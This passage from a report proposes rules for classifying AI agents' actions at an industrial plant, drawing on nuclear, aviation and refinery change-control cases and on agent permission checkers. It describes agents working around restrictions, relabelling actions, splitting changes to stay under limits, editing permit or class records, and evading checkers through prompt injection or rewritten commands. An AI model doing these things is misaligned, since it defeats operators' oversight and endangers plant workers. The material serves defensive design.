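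The US Chemical Safety Board investigated such a case at BP's Texas City refinery. During an overhaul in 2005, a maintenance contractor accidentally swapped two pipe elbows of the same size, one of alloy steel and one of carbon steel. Hot, high-pressure hydrogen weakened the carbon steel elbow, which burst after about three months. The resulting fire caused about $30 million of damage. A management-of-change procedure could not have caught the mistake by itself, because nobody had requested a change.

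Replacing an agent's language model can look like a replacement in kind, because the new version may have the same name, connections and permissions as the old one. But no design specification is detailed enough to settle whether it is, since nobody can list everything the old model would have done with the feed setpoint. The plant should therefore treat a new model as a change, even if the supplier calls it a routine update.

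### How a nuclear plant decides whether to ask

American nuclear plants use a formal two-stage method to sort changes by the approval they need. Under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, a plant can alter its equipment or procedures without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), provided that the change passes certain tests.

The plant first does a quick screening, which asks whether the change affects a function that its safety analysis relies on, the way people or equipment perform that function, or the evaluations which show that it works. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry, argued in comments on the rule that a change affecting none of these can't meet the criteria that require prior approval. The NRC agrees that only changes with adverse effects need a full evaluation, because the others would always pass it.

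The second stage is an evaluation against eight criteria. The plant needs a licence amendment if the change would do any of these:

- increase the frequency or consequences of an accident more than minimally
- increase the likelihood or consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally
- create a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
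- depart from the calculation method that the safety analysis uses.

The "more than minimal" wording dates from a revision of the rule that NRC staff presented to the commission (NRC, 1999). It gave plants limited flexibility to make changes without approval.

The reasoning behind the screening holds only if the screening is correct. If a plant describes a change misleadingly, the change can drop out at the first stage, and nobody asks the eight questions about it. The main protection is later review. A plant that does not seek an amendment must document its reasons, and NRC inspectors review a sample of these decisions, including changes that the plant screened out.

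The NRC rejected a commenter's comparison of this system with an FAA process because the FAA process dealt with new approvals. That reason is less convincing for the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved by amending an existing certificate. The FAA therefore faced a similar question about how much of the earlier approval still applied.

### One project or several

Under US air-pollution rules, a factory needs a major review if a change would raise its emissions by more than a set amount. Suppose the threshold is 40 tons a year and a new production line would add 60. The owner could avoid the review by building the line in two halves, each adding 30 tons. The Environmental Protection Agency's policy on "project aggregation" aims to prevent this kind of splitting (EPA, 2018).

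Under the policy, which adopts the interpretation in EPA (2009), a factory must add up the emissions of changes that are "substantially related", which usually means that one depends on the other technically or economically. Changes don't meet this test just because they happen at about the same time or both support the plant's basic purpose, according to ISHN's *EPA issues final rule for determining new source review permitting*. Changes three or more years apart are presumed to be unrelated unless evidence shows otherwise. The agency suspended the policy for years while reconsidering it, then put it into effect with EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018).

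The nuclear industry has a similar test in NEI 96-07, its guidance on 10 CFR 50.59. NEI (2000) is a revised draft submitted to the NRC in February 2000, and the NRC endorsed the version from that November. Under the guidance, plants should consider changes together if they are interdependent or jointly address one problem. For example, if a larger pump needs more cooling water, the plant assesses the pump and cooling changes together. It screens unrelated changes separately, even if they happen at the same time.

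Combining changes can also hide a danger, because a beneficial element may make a harmful one look acceptable. Under the guidance, a change with both good and bad effects therefore goes to the full evaluation, which focuses on the bad ones.

Both tests check whether several changes are really one project. This is a good way to catch an owner who splits a project on purpose, but it can miss the combined effect of unrelated changes on a reactor's heat balance. If the plant raised the feed nine times over nine years, each time for a different customer, the increases would probably count as unrelated under both policies, but the balance point would still end up at 95 °C. A plant therefore has to add up changes by their effect as well as by their purpose.

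### The same instruction in another manual

A change can get less review because of the document it is made in. The FAA approves an aircraft's flight manual but not the separate operations manual that crews use. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that contradictory FAA guidance had allowed Boeing to keep most operating procedures in the operations manual, where it could change them without certification oversight. The review team did not accuse Boeing of breaking a rule.

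MCAS used a less guarded route within the aircraft itself. The stabiliser normally trims an aircraft, balancing it so that the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling the control column. MCAS moved the stabiliser to change how heavy the column felt, a use that the team said the regulations had never accounted for. A review organised around parts and their usual purposes can easily miss a familiar part used for a new purpose.

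The nuclear rule deals with some of this by covering methods and evaluations as well as equipment. An engineer who can't justify a higher temperature limit under the approved calculation needs a review before switching to a more generous calculation.

Agents can also work around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had done so in most of the incidents in which it had taken unintended actions on real websites.

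### Temporary changes and emergencies

Special states such as maintenance are hard to deal with because some justify a lighter review. A nuclear plant that shields a pipe for two days of maintenance should not need the same process as one that redesigns the pipe. NEI therefore explains that 10 CFR 50.59 does not apply to temporary changes that support maintenance. The plant assesses their risk under a different regulation, the Maintenance Rule.

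This exemption has two good features. It replaces one review with another, and it has a time limit. Under the guidance, 10 CFR 50.59 applies if the plant expects a temporary alteration to stay in place for more than 90 days while the reactor is producing power. Without such a limit, a change would count as temporary only because somebody intended it to be when it began.

Emergencies leave less time to review changes. In November 1998 a storm cut the power to the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and left a large drum partly full of hot, tarry oil. Workers could not cool it with steam and water as usual, so they left it to cool by itself. When they opened it the next day, hot oil poured out and caught fire, and six people died. The Chemical Safety Board later cited the accident in arguing that management of change should cover improvised procedures in abnormal situations as well as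 new equipment.

The storm was a real emergency, and the Equilon crew were not trying to avoid a review. But the urgent part was over once power returned, and they could have taken longer to decide how to open the drum. Likewise, an agent that reports an emergency on the example reactor may be right about the coolant pump and still have no good reason to skip the review of the restart.

### A baseline that moves

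Every test of whether a change is small needs something to compare it with. Under NEI 96-07, a plant may increase the calculated radiation dose from an accident by up to 10 per cent of the gap between the current figure and the regulatory limit, provided that the result also stays below a fixed guideline value. The current figure moves after each change. If M is the original gap, the gap after n changes of the maximum size is

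M × 0.9ⁿ

After seven such changes, less than half of the original margin is left, although each change counted as minimal. The fixed guideline value is the more important part of the test because it prevents repeated changes from using up almost all of the margin.

A change can also be put in too low a class because the baseline it is compared with is wrong. Nuclear plant operators compare each change with the plant's safety analysis report, so a change to a function that the report omits or describes incorrectly may not trigger a review. For this reason, after problems at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, NRC staff (1997) linked the content of these reports to the control of changes.

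In aircraft certification, the same problem can build up over decades. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must show that the changed parts and anything they affect comply with the applicable standards, but need not reassess the rest. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that it worked for individual changes but not for their cumulative effects. The sensors that gave MCAS false readings were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not alter them, so they counted as unaffected even though MCAS made their failures much more dangerous.

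The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation recommended updating the rule to deal with new technology in existing aircraft (DOT OIG, 2021). The office still lists this recommendation as open.

Changing the classification table has the widest effect because it moves many actions at once. It can be legitimate if people do it openly. For example, the NRC published guidance that has let American nuclear plants use different criteria in place of those in 10 CFR 50.59 since June 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*. On the example plant, it would be a mistake to move "replace a sensor reading" from "reconfigure controls" to "adjust within limits" because operators complain about the delays, without asking whether the hazard has changed.

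### Intent, pressure and honest error

The 737 MAX record contains evidence for all three explanations. The 2013 minutes show that some employees chose a description partly to avoid extra scrutiny, which is evidence of intent, but no senior managers were at the meeting. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that it was "difficult to know" whether Boeing had deliberately deceived people by leaving MCAS out of the manuals and not sharing its test data, or had shown poor judgement. Boeing later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in criminal penalties and compensation (DOT OIG, *Semiannual Report to Congress*, 2021), but this was a settlement, not a court's verdict on the engineers' motives.

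Boeing wanted pilots to be able to switch from the previous 737 without simulator training, and a new function put that goal at risk. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of "undue pressure" on Boeing employees who made certification decisions for the FAA. People in that position may find the cheaper classification more persuasive each time without ever deciding to mislead anybody.

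It is also plausible that Boeing's engineers relied in good faith on a precedent that did not fit. The same team reported that the engineers did not see MCAS as novel, partly because a military tanker already had a function of that name. But the tanker's version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation.

The distinction matters when assigning blame, but much less when a plant decides how to classify an action. DOT OIG found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A dangerous change can therefore end up in too low a class without anyone breaking a rule.

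It is even harder to establish why an agent described an action as it did. An agent that calls a new control calculation "sensor maintenance" may have copied the phrase from an old log, or it may have learned that requests with that label are approved faster. The operator can't tell which from the wording, and the effect on the reactor is the same either way.

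## Rules that keep an action in its class

If a plant classifies actions in a way that an agent's wording can't affect, it doesn't have to work out what the agent meant by "sensor maintenance". Six rules largely achieve this, and together they cover the five ways companies have put changes in too low a class.

### Classify the command and its effect

An agent could describe replacing a drifting sensor's reading as maintenance, calibration or a data correction. Whichever label it uses, the control system receives the same write to the same address, so software should classify the action by that write.

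AuthGuard-R, Chepuri and Srivastava's checking program for robots, first translates every command into a standard record. The record lists the type of action, the object, the start and end locations, the numerical values, the tool and the source of the information. If a field is missing or ambiguous, the program rejects the command or asks for clarification. It must not guess, for example by substituting the nearest object it knows. A risk function then scores the standard record in the robot's current state, and the score sets the number of approvals:

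| Risk score | Approvals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below the first threshold | One | Moving along a public corridor |
| Between the thresholds | Two | Entering a restricted area |
| Above the second threshold | A set number from a larger group | Disabling a safety interlock |

The function uses only the standard record, so the language model can't lower the score by describing the action differently. The example plant is stricter in the last row, since no number of approvals lets an agent disable an interlock on the reactor.

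*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar record for agents that work with files, code and email. The record contains a capability from a fixed list, a target, the expected effect, and the source, which is the document or other resource that prompted the agent to act. For an edit to the recorded strength of the reactor's raw material, the effect might be "double the feed" and the source a maintenance log. The effect determines how dangerous the edit is, and an investigator can use the source to trace what prompted it.

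*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* describes the Open Agent Trust System, which applies the same rule to computer commands. A fixed program that contains no language model compares each command with 33 classes and returns the most severe match. Commands in 13 of the classes, including credential access and destructive commands, can never run unattended, however good the agent's record. The program reads only the command, so the result does not depend on the agent's history or explanation. When its developers classified 200 commands twice, with different agent histories, every command got the same class both times.

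The developers also measured how far an agent's commands depart from its instructions. A live agent followed 39 published guides and ran 144 commands, only two of which appeared word for word in the guides. Fifty had a type of consequence that no code in the guide the agent was following had. All 50 fell into the system's generic class, so a reviewer who classified the guides would not have missed anything severe in this sample, but would mostly have been judging commands that the agent never ran.

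Translation can go wrong too. The developers rewrote dangerous commands in 59 ways that left the effect unchanged, and the program recognised 75 per cent of the rewrites. It also wrongly rated a command as destructive because a dangerous phrase appeared in the text of a file the command was creating. Chepuri and Srivastava warn that a faulty translator could turn two different commands into the same record.

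Actions are easier to classify in a plant than on a computer's command line. A command line accepts endless variations of text, whereas a control system accepts writes to a finite list of values, and the hazard-study team has already traced what each value affects. The main exception is a command that carries a program or a script, because the address doesn't show what the program will do. The plant should class these commands as reconfiguring controls, or higher if somebody has shown that the program can reach a safeguard.

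### Give unknown commands the highest class

A software update can add a command that the classification table doesn't list. The Open Agent Trust System puts such a command into a generic class, whose commands need approval at first but can later run unattended. Waghmare and Sufi put it in the highest of their five classes. The highest class is the better choice for a plant, because nobody knows yet whether the new command affects the rinse tank or the trip. On the example plant, agents can't run commands in the highest class, so they can't run the new one until the hazard-study team has classified it.

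Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels that software suppliers attach to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive", into their own classes for 481 tools. The result differed from their draft ratings for 118. Under the labels, 20 tools that the ratings would have stopped would have run without approval, and 41 that the ratings would have let through would have been stopped. The draft ratings may also be wrong, but the disagreement is too large for a plant to adopt suppliers' labels unchecked.

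This rule could cause harm if an update renamed the command that starts the standby coolant pump and the main pump then failed. The plant can prevent this by comparing its command list before and after each update, and keeping the agent disconnected until every command that moves the plant towards a safe state works again. Deciding in advance what replaces a blocked command also helps. In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), which sorts agents' actions into seven classes, software can replace a risky action with a pre-approved one or a record of what the agent intended. On the reactor, the replacement could be to hold the current setpoints, log the request and call the operator.

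Doubtful cases need the same treatment as unknown ones. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, had two people rate the risk of 100 software tools and used the higher rating wherever the two disagreed. They reasoned that too high a rating only adds an approval, while too low a rating can give an agent a dangerous tool.

### Rate linked steps by their combined effect

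Suppose the example plant lets the agent move the reactor's temperature setpoint by up to 0.5 °C at a time without asking. Each full step raises the heat output by about 3.5 per cent, which the cooling handles easily. Sixteen of these steps take the setpoint from 80 °C to 88 °C and raise the heat output by 74 per cent. At one step every 15 minutes, this takes less than four hours.

The high alarm at 88 °C would sound only at the end. If the cooling then failed, the reactor would reach the trip point after about five minutes instead of 15, and the alarm could give no warning because it would already be on.

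A limit on the total change prevents this. Let S be the setpoint that the agent requests and B the baseline, the last value that a person approved as normal. The software allows a step without approval only if

|S − B| ≤ 2 °C

With B at 80 °C, the agent can take four steps, to 82 °C. The fifth would put the setpoint at 82.5 °C, so it goes to a person. But the limit works only if the baseline stays still:

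| When the baseline moves | Which of the 16 steps go to a person |
|---|---|
| Never during the series | The fifth and every later step |
| After every step, to the new setpoint | None, because each step is only 0.5 °C from the last |
| Every midnight, to the current setpoint | None, if the agent takes four steps a day and reaches 88 °C on the fourth day |
| Whenever a person approves a step | The fifth, tenth and fifteenth |

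The limits in the second and third rows never stop anything. The last row looks reasonable, but the person who gets the third request sees a change from 87.0 °C to 87.5 °C, which seems trivial. Approving one step should therefore not change the baseline. Changing the baseline is a separate decision, and the request for it should show the total change since the original design. The plant also needs a fixed maximum, such as 85 °C, that no series of approvals can exceed.

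With a fixed baseline, an agent that has a good reason to run the reactor at 84 °C will keep interrupting the operator. These interruptions are useful because they show that an engineer should decide once whether to make 84 °C the new baseline.

The agent can also stay within every individual limit but leave too little safety margin by changing several things at once. Suppose the plant's operators want at least 13 minutes between a loss of cooling and the trip. Raising the setpoint by 1 °C leaves 13.9 minutes, and raising the feed by 10 per cent leaves 14.1, but doing both leaves 12.7. The software should calculate this time for every request, including the effects of changes that people and other programs have made.

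The main practical difficulty is deciding which steps to count together. A single limit on all changes in a year would soon send every action to a person for approval. The simplest rule is to group changes that affect the same physical quantity, whatever their purpose, and measure their net distance from the baseline. An agent that moves the setpoint up and down all day stays close to the baseline but wears out the valve, so the plant should also cap the number of changes. The software in *Narrow and Deep* does this indirectly with a waiting time.

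Office software has the same problem. The Open Agent Trust System missed all three test cases in which an agent took separate steps to download a program, make it executable and run it, because no single step was dangerous. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that security is a property of an agent's behaviour over time, not of individual actions.

AIRGuard therefore keeps a running record of actions, including blocked ones, and steps up its response to patterns such as reading a secret and then contacting a network. Waghmare and Sufi's software has a similar guard. Once an agent has read any data, the guard puts every action that could send data elsewhere in the highest class, unless the destination is on an approved list. In a replay of recorded runs, the guard would have requested approval for the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where one could be identified, compared with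 18 for a rule that only separated reading from writing. In 1,209 harmless runs, it added nine requests to the 1,895 that the simpler rule produced. All 11 extra catches depended on the assumption that visiting a web page can leak data, so the result may not hold for other kinds of attack.

### Let an action inherit the class of what it enables

The agent may start the standby pump without approval only if the pump has no open maintenance permit. If the agent can also edit the permit register, it can mark a permit as closed and then start the pump while a fitter is working on it. The edit changes one word in a database, but it should be in the same class as starting the pump while a permit is open, which requires dual approval.

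Iyer and Suresh Babu's software hides a dangerous tool from an agent until a trusted step has established a particular fact. For example, the tool for sending email appears only after somebody has confirmed the recipient. They tested seven language models on tasks with planted instructions. The models never called the targeted tool, whereas they called it in a quarter of trials when the software ignored authorisation. But the protection fails if planted text can set the fact itself, because anybody who can mark the recipient as confirmed can, in effect, use the email tool.

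#### Other agents

Passing a task to another agent can also raise its class. Hsu and colleagues note that several agents together can have capabilities that none has alone. On the example plant, the reactor agent might be unable to change the maximum feed, while an engineering agent can change it after a review. If the reactor agent writes a note that the engineering agent mistakes for a review result, writing the note has the same effect as changing the maximum.

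Qin and colleagues deal with part of this by tying each grant of authority to one recipient, a list of targets and an expiry time. A later step can narrow the grant but never widen it. Industrial systems don't seem to have a complete solution yet. In the physical trials reported in *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026), agents built a working sorting application but delegated only after an explicit reminder. The paper calls for research on enforcing delegated authority at the point of action and on transferring permissions along with a task. Until those methods exist, a cautious plant can give the receiving agent only the permissions both agents have.

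#### People

A person can also carry out an agent's action. For example, an agent might issue a work order to subtract 10 °C from the calibration of the trip's thermometer. A technician who treats this as routine raises the actual trip temperature from 95 °C to 105 °C on the agent's behalf. The change needs the same review as one proposed by an engineer, and the work order should show that an agent wrote it. If the reviewers reach their own decision from their own evidence, the agent has only given advice.

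Applied too broadly, this rule would put everything in the highest class, because reading a temperature enables every later decision about it. A useful test is whether a control would have stopped the later action if the earlier one had not happened. Reading the temperature does not remove any control, so it keeps its own class. Closing the permit removes the condition that would have blocked the pump, so it inherits the class of starting the pump. The test is harder to apply when an action weakens a control without removing it, as when an agent moves a minor alarm to another screen and an operator then approves a feed change without seeing the alarm.

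### Keep the class table outside the agent's authority

An agent that can edit the class table can give itself any permission. The same applies to the hazard study, because the team derives the table from it. The protected list must also include everything else the classification uses, such as the index that links command names to equipment and the readings that determine the plant's state. An agent that could mark the reactor as empty would lower the class of a temperature change without editing the table.

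The Open Agent Trust System does not fully meet this condition, as its developers acknowledge. It runs on the same computer as the agent, so the agent may be able to edit the configuration that installs the check. The system signs its records, so an investigator can detect changes to them, but the agent could still turn off future checks. A plant should run the checker on a separate machine and give the agent no account there.

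Keeping agents out of the hazard study has a drawback, because an agent may notice errors that people have missed. For example, it might find that the coolant valve delivers less coolant than the study assumes. The agent can read the relevant part of a copy and propose a correction, and the hazard-study team can check the evidence and make the change.

### Make classes easy to raise and hard to lower

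An operator who suspects that deposits are building up on the cooling surfaces should be able to immediately require approval for every feed change, without convening a meeting. If the operator is wrong, the plant loses some time. Wrongly removing an approval requirement can do much more harm, so any removal should require evidence and a change review.

AIRGuard applies the same principle to software. Its risk assessment can lead to stricter treatment of an action, but a low risk score can't permit an action outside the user's authority. Waghmare and Sufi require a written reason before anyone lowers a class. If the reason is that the software can restore a saved copy, the software must confirm before each action that the copy exists, or the original class applies. A plant could similarly allow larger feed changes only while it has a working measurement of cooling capacity.

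Some commands, such as the standby pump's emergency start, move the plant towards a safe state. Reclassifying one of these commands should need a review whether the new class is stricter or looser, because an extra approval can also do harm.

People will also hesitate to raise an action's class if undoing the increase takes weeks. The plant can keep the reviewed class on file and have a named engineer confirm or cancel the increase within a few days. Cancelling can only restore the reviewed class, not set a lower one.

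#### How much evidence is enough

Some systems stop asking for approval after ten clean results in a row. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* uses the exact form of the 3/n rule for trials to show why this is too few. To rule out a failure rate of ε or more at 95 per cent confidence, the number N of clean results in a row has to be at least

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε)

Ten clean results can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9 per cent. Stricter tolerances need many more:

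| Highest tolerable failure rate | Clean results needed in a row | Expected approvals to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 | 202 |
| 5 per cent | 59 | 392 |
| 2 per cent | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5 per cent | 598 | 3,807 |

The numbers in the last column are larger because every rejection restarts the count. They are calculated for an agent that fails exactly as often as the tolerance allows, so a better agent would reach the required count sooner. The developers admit that their own product still uses ten.

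Even the last row is too lenient for the reactor's feed, for which the tolerable rate of dangerous changes was 1 in 2,000 with only a hard limit in front of the trip. The count also covers only actions that a reviewer let through, so a good reviewer can make a poor agent look reliable. Because removing the approval step also removes the reviewer, a trial has to count the blocked proposals too.

An agent's clean record is evidence of how often it makes mistakes, so it may justify a lighter tier for small, slow feed changes. It can't lower the consequence level, because the worst outcome of a mistake is still a burst vessel. Only a physical change, such as fitting a feed pump too small to deliver a dangerous flow, can justify a lower level.

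### Language models as risk scorers

A fixed table needs someone to write and maintain it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same drawback in sandboxes, which isolate an agent's tools but need configuring for each new capability. A language model could instead judge requests that nobody anticipated.

Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model*, propose a judge of this kind for company networks. The agent describes its goal, and the judge works in three steps:

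1. It writes a policy that lists the tools the agent needs.
2. It combines the tools' fixed risk scores, for example by taking the highest.
3. It estimates how uncertain it is about its own policy, from 0 to 1.

If the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold, the request goes to a person. In one example, an agent requests a firewall change to isolate a compromised database. The request has a risk score of 9.5 out of 10 and the judge's uncertainty is 0.75. The thresholds are 8.0 and 0.6, so a security analyst has to approve it. A request to count sales leads and post the total has a risk score of 3.0 and an uncertainty of 0.10, so it goes ahead.

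This proposal includes no experiments, and it has a serious weakness for a plant. Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could word its goal to manipulate the judge, and they leave defences to future work. The action's class would then depend on the description again. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* cites earlier research in which attackers evaded security scanners, some of them based on language models, in 36.5 to 100 per cent of cases just by changing how a text was written.

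The uncertainty estimate adds less protection than it seems to, because an agent or a judge that misreads the strength of the raw material may be quite certain of the wrong value. A risk score for each tool is too coarse, because the same tool may write setpoints for both the rinse tank and the reactor. A plant could score each setpoint instead, but those scores would already make up most of a class table.

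Anthropic's permission check for its coding agent uses a model to judge each action. According to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, this model never receives the results of the agent's tool calls, which reduces the risk of manipulation because instructions hidden in a file can't reach it that way. Resilient Cyber reports that, on Anthropic's own benchmarks, the check mistakenly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of actions in which the agent overstepped.

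Language models are still useful as scorers if their scores can only raise an action's class. A model might flag a request to test the trip because it follows three failed attempts to run the reactor hotter, a sequence that no rule in the table covers. If the model doesn't flag the request, the action keeps its class from the fixed table, so the plant is no worse off than it would be without the model.

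Software has to enforce the restriction, because instructions to the agent are much weaker. Qin and colleagues found that attacks on a GPT-5.4-mini agent succeeded in 22 per cent of cases with no defence, 17 per cent when AIRGuard's policy was only in the agent's prompt, and 4 per cent when software enforced the policy.

### Audits that reveal drift

A class that was correct when assigned can be wrong a year later. At least three warning signs of this can appear in the checker's log.

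#### Actions just under a limit

If the agent's temperature steps varied evenly between 0 and 0.5 °C, about 20 out of 200 would be between 0.45 and 0.5 °C. If the log shows 90, the 0.5 °C limit is affecting the size of the steps the agent takes. This may be innocent, because an agent that needs a large change will take the largest steps it can. The auditor should look at where each series ends. If 30 series stop at exactly 2 °C from the baseline and only one continues to the step that needs approval, the agent is probably trying to avoid needing approval.

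#### A falling average class

Classes don't form a single ranking, so it is easier to track the share of actions that need a person's approval. Suppose the share falls from 12 per cent in January to 4 per cent in June. The agent's work may have changed, or somebody may have changed the table. The auditor can separate these by running both months' actions through both versions of the table:

| Share that needs a person | January's table | June's table |
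|---|---|---|
| January's actions | 12 per cent | 5 per cent |
| June's actions | 11 per cent | 4 per cent |

In this invented case, almost all of the fall comes from the table, so the auditor should read the reviews that changed it. If it had come from the actions, the auditor would check whether the agent had found a less guarded way to do the same things. The comparison needs a checker that gives the same answer every time, which is another advantage of fixed rules over a language model. The auditor also needs to know which version of the checker produced each result, because the Open Agent Trust System's classes for some commands changed between releases.

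#### Retries after a refusal

Some systems are designed to let an agent retry. *Adaptive Control of Scientific Instruments with Nonstationary Responses through Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes software that rejects an agent's unsuitable settings and reports which condition they broke, so that the agent can propose better ones. After repeated failures, a person is brought in. Anthropic's coding agent likewise stops for a person after it has been refused three times in a row or 20 times in total.

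The auditor should separate retries that reduce the effect from those that reach the same effect by another route, because a count of refusals alone would not distinguish them. If the checker refuses a 10 per cent increase in feed, asking for 5 per cent is a correction. Asking to change the recorded strength of the raw material is not a correction, because it could still raise the feed by the refused 10 per cent.

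Staff can also test the classification without waiting for warning signs. The Open Agent Trust System's developers did this with their rewritten commands, and a plant could do the same for each dangerous outcome. For a doubled feed, the test list would include the feed setpoint, the strength record, a substituted flow reading and a change to the controller's program. If any of these gets a lower consequence level than the others, staff have found a gap that an agent could use.

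### The cost of overrating

Most of these rules raise an action's class, and a class that is too high can stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks. In Iyer and Suresh Babu's experiments, half of the tasks that needed a dangerous tool failed because of a badly chosen setting, although a better setting removed the problem without exposing any tool too early. With Claude Haiku 4.5, AIRGuard cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 18 to 6 per cent on one benchmark, but the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell from 94 to 76 per cent.

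*AgentTrust* (2026) starts from the opposite principle, that a safety system should never block a harmless action and may at worst warn or ask for a review. In a replay of 45,000 actions, its system blocked no harmless ones. The principle works well for most office work and for the middle of a plant's class table, where a doubtful request can wait for a person, but not for safeguards, where the plant has to refuse even proposals that might well be harmless.

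Asking for a review can also add risk. Suppose the agent makes 2,000 feed changes and 10,000 rinse-tank adjustments a year, and somebody rates them all as severe. One approver would then get about 33 requests a day instead of five or six, and the year's two dangerous feed changes would be among 12,000 requests instead of 2,000. By the practice formula of Bridges and colleagues, which may not fit approvals closely, the approver's error probability would rise about thirtyfold, so overrating the tank adjustments would make the reactor less safe.

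Much of this burden is avoidable. In one of the Open Agent Trust System's experiments, 145 of 170 interruptions (85 per cent) concerned ordinary commands. A policy that let these commands run unattended would have removed those interruptions without affecting the dangerous classes. The example plant could give unknown commands the highest class but require the hazard-study team to review each one within a week. It could also look for classes in which approvers have accepted every genuine request for months. If those approvers also catch planted errors, the class is probably too high, and the log already contains the evidence for a review to lower it.
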